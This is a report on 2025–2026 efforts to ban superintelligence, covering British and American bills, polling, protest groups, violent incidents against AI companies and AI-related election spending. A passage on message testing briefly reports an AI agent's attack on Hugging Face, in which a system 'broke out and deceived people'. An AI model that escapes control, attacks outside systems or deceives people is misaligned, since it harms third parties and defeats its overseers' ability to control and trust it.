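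The lawmakers who wrote to Andy Burnham in September made a similar request. According to Stan, they wanted him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to build a "coalition of the willing". Burnham's own plan for the presidency was a "new global code" covering both the benefits and risks of AI. Ben Lake planned to use November's Commons debate to urge him to go further, according to Davies.

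The U.S. Senate already had a more modest proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which the Republican Josh Hawley had introduced three weeks before the statement came out. It would set up a program in the Energy Department to evaluate advanced AI. Sanders and Casar went much further, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on the most advanced AI below that level. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered their bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. If it hasn't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, they would have to introduce it again.

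The day before the text came out, President Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. After that, an American who heard about a bill to ban superintelligence could easily think it would ban all AI.

The campaign made less progress elsewhere. Canada had held hearings earlier, and ControlAI said it was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. There had also been proposals in the European Union. But Breese reported that, as of October 2026, no country had a law specifically about superintelligence.

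### What the polls measured

Supporters of a ban often say the public agrees with them. Their best-known evidence comes from two surveys by the Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement.

The institute published the first survey alongside the statement in October 2025. Of the 2,000 American adults surveyed, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported what the institute called "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the 64% as agreement with the statement. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the survey question did not mention public support as a condition, and some respondents wanted a permanent ban.

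The second survey, of 1,004 likely voters, took place through online panels on February 19 and 20, 2026. The institute weighted the results by age, race, gender, education and 2024 presidential vote. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 69% chose the statement that favored prohibiting superintelligence until there was proof that it met certain conditions.

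In the same survey, 73% wanted to protect children from manipulative AI and 72% wanted AI companies to be legally responsible for harms. Oddly, a ban on an entire line of research had almost as much support as protecting children. Voters may want both, or many respondents may have been expressing a general distrust of AI companies and would have chosen the stricter statement in almost any pair.

The polls therefore show that most Americans don't consider a ban absurd, which is useful to politicians, but not that people would still want one if it had serious drawbacks. A better poll would have a sponsor with no stake in the answer and would ask about a ban that China had refused to join. The polls also don't show that people care much about superintelligence in particular. In another 2026 survey, by the Associated Press and NORC, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's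 effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, and neither bill would do much to reduce that effect.

### Would the bills ban today's AI?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the most detailed case against the American bill. The bill would ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When Sanders and Casar released the text, they said today's models could already automate research and hack into computers. By the sponsors' account, the leading companies would therefore be breaking the law on the day it took effect. Reason also objected that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations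 as well as deliberate ones.

The sponsors' main definition is also so broad that a prosecutor could argue a good chatbot already meets it. Sanders and Casar would ban a system that matches human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, whereas the Future of Life Institute wrote about AI that outperforms all humans at essentially everything.

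ControlAI avoided part of this problem by defining superintelligence by what it could do to a state, such as overpowering the British army, which no chatbot on sale can do. Its rule on automated research is also narrower than the American one. The American bill would make it a crime to have an AI system that plans and runs experiments to build its own successor. A company with such a system could operate under the British draft without breaking the research rule if a person approved the goals and methods before each important stage.

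But the British draft also covers work that makes AI better at "precursor skills", including hacking and manipulating people. If a company's new model was much better at hacking, a court would presume that the company had created a substantial risk of superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had unreasonably ignored that risk. A model that improves at programming will usually improve at hacking too, so ordinary progress could trigger the presumption.

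Some of the bill's breadth is probably unavoidable. A law that applied only once a superintelligence existed would be useless to people who think it could not be controlled, so any serious ban has to stop companies earlier, while their systems still look harmless and useful. Sanders and Casar clearly meant to stop today's leading laboratories, at least for a while, so critics who rightly say the bill would do this are objecting to its aim as much as its drafting.

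Casar later suggested a narrower ban. In early November the testing organization METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at some tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. The next day Casar called for a ban on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He wanted the new Congress to pass a "skinny bill" on that alone, and thought some Republicans might vote for it. The idea is easier to explain than six precursor traits, but the bill would still need to define the term, which the existing text uses only once and does not define.

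### Enforcement and China

ControlAI's draft relies on the fact that training the most powerful models currently takes huge data centers full of specialized chips, which few companies can afford. If training a superintelligence were cheap, even a clear ban would be hard to enforce. Under the draft, the largest suppliers of computing power would have to record who used it, how much and for what, and report any suspicion of illegal work, much as banks report suspicious payments. Inspectors could enter data centers and test the systems there. Ministers could order a company to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if it had not broken the law.

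These powers would work less well as training became cheaper, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want such a low limit on private chips. Even a temporary ban could still be worthwhile, because researchers could use the delay to learn how to control these systems. In a Lords debate in January 2026, a peer said earlier international agreements were imperfect but had made the world safer, according to Parallel Parliament. The peer also cited the British committee that recommended a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos, long before scientists could keep an embryo alive for that long. This example supports regulating a technology before it exists, but it is less useful on enforcement, because no country expected to gain a military advantage by experimenting on older embryos.

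The objection that American politicians raise most is competition with China. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, wrote that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does" (ITIF, 2026). He thought a ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the danger.

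Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States could do the same with China. His bill would make such agreements official policy. But the American ban and pause would not depend on China's agreement, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory pause at home without an international deal. Castro's objection is therefore stronger against this bill than against the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose, which would bind both countries.

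The two sides mostly disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If the first country to build one could control it, it would be very dangerous for the United States to stop alone. If nobody could, China would gain nothing by building one first, and its leaders would have their own reasons to agree to a ban. This argument is harder to make for the pause on less powerful systems. Those systems can still be useful to an army or an economy, so an American pause could give China a real advantage.

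### Lost benefits and lost allies

Castro also argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, while many of the worst dangers were still speculative. Advocates of a ban mostly agree about the benefits but think people can have them without superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute wrote in a preface to the statement that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", and both Casar and Sobel mentioned medicine when they presented their bills.

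That is a good answer for a ban on superintelligence alone, but only a partial one for a bill that also pauses advanced AI, because the general models that might become dangerous also write software and help chemists. A long pause would delay some treatments. Sanders's office pointed out that the companies had made similar promises. OpenAI and Meta had pledged to halt development, and Anthropic to pause it or delay new releases, if their technology outran their safeguards. The bill would not leave it to the companies to decide when that had happened.

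The last worry was that advocates who asked for a ban might lose what access they had to an administration that wanted to win the AI race. Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had campaigned against the moratorium on state laws, did not back the ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes its head, Brendan Steinhauser, as saying that the two deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, a version of the idea that the White House could accept without following a progressive senator.

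Soares would say that the alternative is never asking for what one thinks necessary. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) similarly urged governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot". By then asking was less risky for them, because several heads of AI companies were publicly calling for limits of their own. But the American bill lost some of the statement's bipartisan appeal. Bannon had signed the statement, and he and Sanders attended the same conference on AI in September. The following week two leading progressives introduced the bill without a Republican partner, and it included a new cabinet department, which few conservatives were likely to vote for. Sobel's bill, by contrast, had support from Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National lawmakers.

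## From autumn 2025: protest, hunger strikes and the fear of violence

The bills in London and Washington had committed sponsors but were far short of a majority. PauseAI, the international protest group, thinks many politicians could accept the argument about superintelligence and still not act, because they would gain nothing by acting. It wants to organize voters who will remember at the next election what their representatives did.

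### What PauseAI thinks protest is for

PauseAI gives the example of a member of the European Parliament who believes a briefing on superintelligence but does nothing. If her constituents had been writing to her about it for six months, the same briefing might have led her to act, because she could have told her colleagues that voters wanted something done.

Saskia Bricmont, the MEP who asked PauseAI for more public support, is only one politician, and such a request can also be a polite way to decline.

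PauseAI's goal is a treaty, which it thinks would require five things:

- visible public demand
- agreement among experts and other influential people that a pause is the responsible policy
- enough political will in several major powers
- a technical plan for enforcing the treaty
- a movement that can act quickly when some event suddenly makes politicians receptive.

It leaves the second and fourth to researchers and policy groups. The fifth is its main reason for organizing before most voters care, because nobody can build a movement in the few weeks after a disaster.

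Skeptics say politicians will ignore a flood of amateurish letters. PauseAI replies that politicians mostly count such letters, and that expert briefers can supply the arguments. ControlAI's experience partly supports the skeptics, because its mass emails produced only five to ten of its British signatures. But the emails may have made some lawmakers more willing to meet, though nobody measured this.

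PauseAI's best example of successful pressure is its campaign against a company, Google DeepMind. In June 2025 it protested outside the company's London office over what it called broken safety commitments, in what it describes as its biggest protest up to then. Its British branch also wrote an open letter to Demis Hassabis that 60 politicians signed. Press coverage of the letter established that Google had not let the British AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have planned to do so anyway, and early access is much less than a pause, but this is the kind of result the theory predicts.

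### PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023. People often confuse it with two other groups.

| | PauseAI | PauseAI US | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Maxime Fournes, chief executive | Holly Elmore, founder and executive director | Five co-leaders as of April 2026 |
| Where it works | More than 15 countries | United States | San Francisco |
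| Main demand | A pause enforced by treaty | A pause | An end to the development of superintelligence |
| Usual methods | Marches, letters, meetings with politicians | Demonstrations, meetings with members of Congress | Protests and blockades at AI companies |
| Breaking the law | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if nonviolent |

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Fortune (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). They founded Stop AI in 2024 and took ideas from Gene Sharp's 1973 handbook of nonviolent action, whose methods include sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately seeking imprisonment.

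PauseAI wants politicians to see its members as ordinary voters, so it bars them from blocking streets or chaining themselves to doors, and it counts property damage as violence. Kirchner thought such polite protest was inadequate if AI was about to kill everyone. Michaël Trazzi, who had attended a small, brief PauseAI protest, told Transformer that protesters put pressure on a company only if they come every day and are "actually being annoying".

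The difference between PauseAI and PauseAI US is less clear. PauseAI lists Elmore on its website among the leaders of its national chapters, and it did not explain in its 2026 fundraising appeal how the two groups' approaches differed. PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its solutions. PauseAI puts more emphasis on keeping members focused on catastrophe, though it too has campaigned on jobs and marched with groups that care mainly about present harms.

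### Hunger strikes, marches and a jail sentence

In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Trazzi spent a week fasting outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. The strikers addressed the companies directly, whereas climate activists had used hunger strikes to press governments. The strikes got attention in the press and online, but the companies went on building more powerful models.

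About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, one of the organizers, called it the largest AI safety protest so far. The marchers demanded a pause, and the BBC and MIT Technology Review covered the march. PauseAI also reports that at the closing assembly, people who had come because of AI's present harms ended up supporting a pause.

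The next month Trazzi organized a protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race. Transformer estimated the crowd outside Anthropic's office at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men, although a 2025 Seismic report had found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Nate Soares and Elmore spoke. The protesters asked each company's chief executive to promise to pause if all the others did. The demand was modest, since no company would have to pause until its rivals agreed, but Transformer mentions no response from the companies.

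These numbers are small compared with the opposition to data centers. At about the time of the London march, 1,800 people in a small Pennsylvania town signed a petition against a proposed data center, and the project did not go ahead. However, no single town can stop superintelligence the way it can refuse a data center.

Stop AI's blockades had more serious consequences for participants. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, went to jail for refusing to leave when police broke up a blockade of OpenAI's entrance. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) identifies her as the first person to receive a jail sentence for protesting against AI. The district attorney welcomed the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters "can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, complained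 that she was in jail while AI executives who say their products might cause extinction were free. Kaufmyn had wanted to "sound the alarm", and her jail sentence probably spread her message further than the blockade did.

### The threat to OpenAI in November 2025

Kirchner had often publicly committed to nonviolence. In October 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner's. On November 16 the two men argued over the wording for a demonstration. According to Hall, Kirchner demanded the group's money that evening and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Hall says Kirchner apologized the next morning but also said "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me".

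Stop AI expelled Kirchner. On November 21, he was due in court with Kaufmyn and Reichstadter for blocking OpenAI's doors. Stop AI had invited reporters to a press conference that morning. Techdirt quotes his statement in the invitation that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was equivalent to allowing the murder of people he loved. He did not come to court. Members of the group found his apartment unlocked and empty, and warned the police and several AI companies that he might be dangerous.

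OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. A company message said that Kirchner had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to a Wired report quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (2025). No attack followed, and in April 2026 Kirchner was still missing.

Kirchner helped found Stop AI. The account of what he said and did that week comes from his former colleagues, and he has not given his own. Those colleagues also raised the alarm, as one would want a nonviolent group to do.

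### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had also written online about the danger of extinction from AI.

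His connection to the protest groups was much weaker than Kirchner's. PauseAI said he had joined its public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. One, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had joined its public forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told firmly that it would. Both groups said he had never been a member. Elmore said the chat server was separate from the channels her American group uses to organize.

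Both groups condemned the attack, but many people outside the field did not. Instagram users posting under their full names joked about it or asked how to pay the attacker's bail. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

### Does talk of extinction lead to violence?

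Critics blamed the advocates' message. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence. She named Yudkowsky in particular. She accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence but thought Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom".

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against treating people who want AI regulation or a pause as if they wanted to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring their concerns could increase resentment and, at the margins, lead to more extreme behavior.

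Cautious advocates had worried about this before either event. Leicht had written that a popular campaign would associate serious safety organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Days after the lockdown, Transformer asked whether that was now happening. But after the attack on Altman's house, it published the opposite argument, that the field had alarmed people without building organizations through which they could act lawfully. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made her group's work more important, because the work gave people "something other than violence to do".

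The journalist Jasmine Sun made a broader version of this point in a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. When American factories automated in the twentieth century, unions could bargain over the new machines, but most office workers today have no union and no other way to influence how their employers use AI. Sun expects them to express their anger in other ways, sometimes violently.

Weiss-Blatt is surely right that the message matters. Someone who believes a company is about to kill his family has a motive for violence that someone worried about an electricity bill lacks. But other concerns about AI have led to violence too. Sun mentioned that after a politician backed a data center, someone shot at his home. Transformer pointed out that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to many attacks on oil executives. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because few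 climate activists expect everyone to die within five years.

Despite the danger, advocates should not hide a warning that may be true, but they should say whenever they give it that violence is wrong and would not work. Killing one executive would leave the other companies building the same thing. PauseAI believes being associated with violence could be catastrophic for its movement, and its policy is to denounce anyone who advocates violence and refuse to work with them.

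The attack does not seem to have stopped politicians from supporting the cause. Five months later, more than 70 British lawmakers signed the letter asking for a ban on superintelligence, and Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in Congress.

### Which warnings make people act

PauseAI needs people to act as well as agree. Most people tell pollsters they want stricter rules on AI, but few join a group or write to a politician. Social Change Lab called this a "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal on Manifund for an experiment on the subject.

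In March 2026 the lab published the results of an experiment that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. The lab had registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to pick the results they like. On its index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to human relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index is probably scaled to the highest result, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act.

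More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the experiment measured some behavior as well as intentions. But signing a petition online is much easier than spending a day protesting outside an office. The lab warned in its proposal that messages that work in an experiment may fail outside it. The lab also has ties to the climate movement: its founder worked with Extinction Rebellion, and its donors include the Climate Emergency Fund. Random assignment limits how much these ties could have affected the result, though the lab still chose and wrote the texts.

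Seismic had reached a similar conclusion about extinction, the message that matters most to PauseAI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Seismic researchers and co-authors, combined surveys from five countries with a test of actual messages on 1,063 people. It found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people and extinction had the least. The other study ranked jobs only in the middle, so organizers should not rely too heavily on either ranking.

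A Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people suggests that worry about extinction is also declining. The share concerned about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, though such a large drop may partly reflect differences in the questions or the people asked. In the same research, 70% wanted humans to stay in control of decisions, which is close to what safety advocates want but sounds less frightening.

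People may still be open to persuasion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk on extinction risk, which included a conversation between two sides. The audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% agreed afterward that the risk should be a global priority. But an audience that started at 50% is hardly typical of the public, and the survey measured beliefs rather than actions.

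Real incidents may change which messages work. The two big experiments took place before OpenAI disclosed its agent's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held that July and August, in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard each message. The most effective sequence began with jobs, children and data centers, moved to the Hugging Face attack, and only then raised catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how the whole country would react, but the finding makes sense because extinction sounds less like science fiction to someone who has just heard about an AI system that broke out and deceived people.

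### What climate protest can and cannot teach

Researchers know much more about disruptive protest on climate change than on AI. Jarren Nylund and colleagues at the University of Queensland ran two studies of what they call the "climate activist's dilemma". Disruptive protests may raise awareness and move some people to act, but they can turn the public against the protesters. The researchers found no evidence that such protests reduce support for the wider climate movement or for climate action, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). One of the studies used only 178 psychology students, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

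British research suggests the same. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports weak effects on people who had read one news article about a protest. Nobody knows whether such effects build up over many articles or fade. Extinction Rebellion's protests of April 2019 seem to have strengthened environmental attitudes without polarizing them, but did not lead to better policy or a large increase in activism.

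The most encouraging example is Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. Most people disliked the group, but Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups win policy changes. This would be a positive radical flank effect.

Stop AI might help PauseAI in the same way, but there are several reasons for doubt:

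- Most British people already wanted more action on climate change, so a roadblock reminded them of something they believed. Many people would hear the case against superintelligence for the first time from someone blocking a door.
- Insulate Britain wanted something that a government could start paying for at once. A worldwide pause needs the agreement of rival powers.
- Climate groups disagree about a great deal but all want to limit warming. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab doubts that people worried about copyright, data centers and superintelligence could agree on a single goal.
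- The public has to be able to tell moderates from radicals. After the attack on Altman's house, Fortune had to explain to its readers that PauseAI and Stop AI were different groups.

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade. But that campaign took 20 years to win its first major law, and many AI safety advocates think they have less than five.

The climate studies also concern roadblocks and similar disruption, not firebombs. Rogers thinks that radicals can help a cause by drawing attention to it, but that violence can tarnish the whole movement. The research therefore gives some support to Kaufmyn's blockade and the hunger strikes, but none to attacking someone's home.

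PauseAI may find another of Social Change Lab's experiments more useful. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73% of people in the United Kingdom thought protest rarely, if ever, makes a difference. The researchers tested five ways of defending the right to protest on about 3,500 adults. Only a text about protests that had worked changed what people did. It raised by two percentage points the share who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP. AI protesters have few victories to put in such a text, so Google's decision to give the British institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro may help PauseAI recruit people, even if the protests were only partly responsible for it.

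## August 2025 to November 2026: safety advocates enter election campaigns

Advisers and protesters had little influence over an official who had nothing to lose by ignoring them. Spending on elections was a third option, since a group with enough money can help replace an official, or at least make him think it might. The AI industry spent on elections on a large scale before the safety advocates did.

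In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). It is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million (Sataua 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The donors wanted light regulation and a single national AI standard to replace the state laws that Congress had just refused to block. Leading the Future's arms include Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

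Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such committees are partly trying to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future signaled that it would target anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. Even a legislator who favored a safety bill might not support it if that meant facing several million dollars of hostile advertising.

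### Public First Action

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in late 2025 to send the opposite signal. Carson, who was also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards" (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*).

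Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of organization that is allowed to lobby and do some election work. It is linked to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First supports candidates from either party. Having founders and committees from both parties was meant to keep AI safety from becoming a Democratic cause, a danger Leicht had described in February 2025.

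Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented this as support for candidates, but the terms barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. In July Anthropic gave another $20 million and also ruled out spending on state and local candidate elections, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). The group could still spend the money on lobbying and on issue advertisements, which discuss a subject without asking people to vote for a candidate. Each gift was about 20 times the $1.01 million that Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* had reported in autumn 2025 as Anthropic's record for a quarter's lobbying.

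The restrictions matter less than they appear to, because if Anthropic pays for the lobbying and issue advertisements, Public First Action can send more of its other donors' money to the super PACs.

In June 2026 the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic had not yet made its second gift, so it had supplied at most a quarter of the total. Little of the money was in the three super PACs, which held about $2.1 million at the end of June, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Much of the safety side's election money had gone into a single Manhattan district.

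### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety bill. When he ran for the House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up, Leading the Future made him its main target.

It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary. Safety-minded super PACs together spent about $19 million supporting him, including about $15 million from Public First. Another of these super PACs, Dream NYC, drew on staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. A government accountability group said Dream NYC's close ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination. In total, outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the 2026 elections.

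On June 23 Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. No AI company had spent much to elect Lasher, though the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him. In his victory speech Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on children, jobs or the environment.

The industry's spending had not produced a nominee who opposed regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on building data centers, and promised after the primary to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. AI groups had spent $27 million on a race between two men whose AI policies differed little. Kovacevich thought Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion", but Bores's defeat prevented that.

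Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, saw the loss as a near success. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". That may be partly right, since the attacks made Bores nationally known. But Calvin leaves out the $19 million that safety groups spent to promote Bores. Nobody can tell from one race how much of his rise came from the backlash and how much from the advertising.

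The race is also an ambiguous warning to other politicians who want to regulate AI. They could conclude that the industry will spend $8 million to stop them, or that the other side will spend more than twice as much to help them. In Utah's primaries on the same day, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his state Senate race. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had campaigned against money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs".

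### What the groups spent, and who won

By one count, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by the election on November 3, 2026. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) used a different tracker and counted $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted tougher rules. Carson's group complained that "anti-regulatory voices" were trying to buy the election, but its own side spent over 50% more on candidates than the industry side did.

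Leading the Future could have closed the gap, since its network still had $34 million in cash on October 26, just over a week before the election, and had spent only $7.4 million on general election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described the industry's super PACs changing tactics amid a backlash from both parties. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

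Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. Leading the Future also backed Republicans who lost House races in Montana and North Carolina, and Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who won.

Public First backed some notable winners, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will represent San Francisco in Congress. It also spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, Moskowitz's Republican opponent, who lost.

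Democrats won both houses of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. Sorting the candidates Gage names by party shows how much this mattered:

| Network | Democrats it backed who won | Republicans it backed who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, in competitive races | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

The two networks wanted opposite policies but had nearly the same results. A candidate's party predicted the outcome far better than the source of the AI money did. Every Democrat in the table won, whichever network paid for the advertisements, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. The sample is small, and the networks did not choose their candidates at random.

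### Winning a race and causing the win

A super PAC's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because the group chooses which races to enter. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this using Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. An industry newsletter credited Fairshake with backing winners in 86 of its 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats, so its victories there are weak evidence of influence.

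Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the one Republican on Gage's list whom Public First helped to win. Defending Our Values spent about $274,000 to support him, while Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, roughly fifty times as much. If outside money won Ricketts the race, it therefore probably did not come from the safety advocates.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, the two groups with a perfect record, had much the same advantage from the Democratic wave. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI industry employees and teachers' unions, and one of Tomorrow Together's leaders is a former Kamala Harris campaign official. Both groups object mainly to who controls AI, and they campaigned against candidates rather than for them. By Gage's count, all eleven of their general election targets lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten candidates, nine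 of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. A national swing to the Democrats cannot easily explain the defeat of the tenth candidate, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat who lost his seat in Los Angeles.

Concern about AI may have helped produce the Democratic wave, regardless of what the super PACs did. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought anger about data centers had contributed to Democratic victories, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had at least a major influence on their vote. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, instead emphasized the war with Iran and rising costs.

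The exit poll probably overstates AI's effect, because people can easily agree that an issue was a major factor when a pollster names it, even if they would rank other issues higher. When Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th, although it had risen faster than any other issue. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

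The ballot measures are the clearest evidence of what voters wanted, because they did not involve party candidates. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local contests across ten states. Candidates had noticed the same mood. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight is a campaign group that wants Democrats to keep using this message, but it reasonably points out that campaigns test a message before spending heavily on it. Most of the advertisements were about the cost of living, data centers or corruption. One attacked Laurie Buckhout, the Republican who lost in North Carolina, for having an AI super PAC's support. Some warned of AI's dangers, but the votes against data centers do not show that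 voters wanted safety tests on advanced models.

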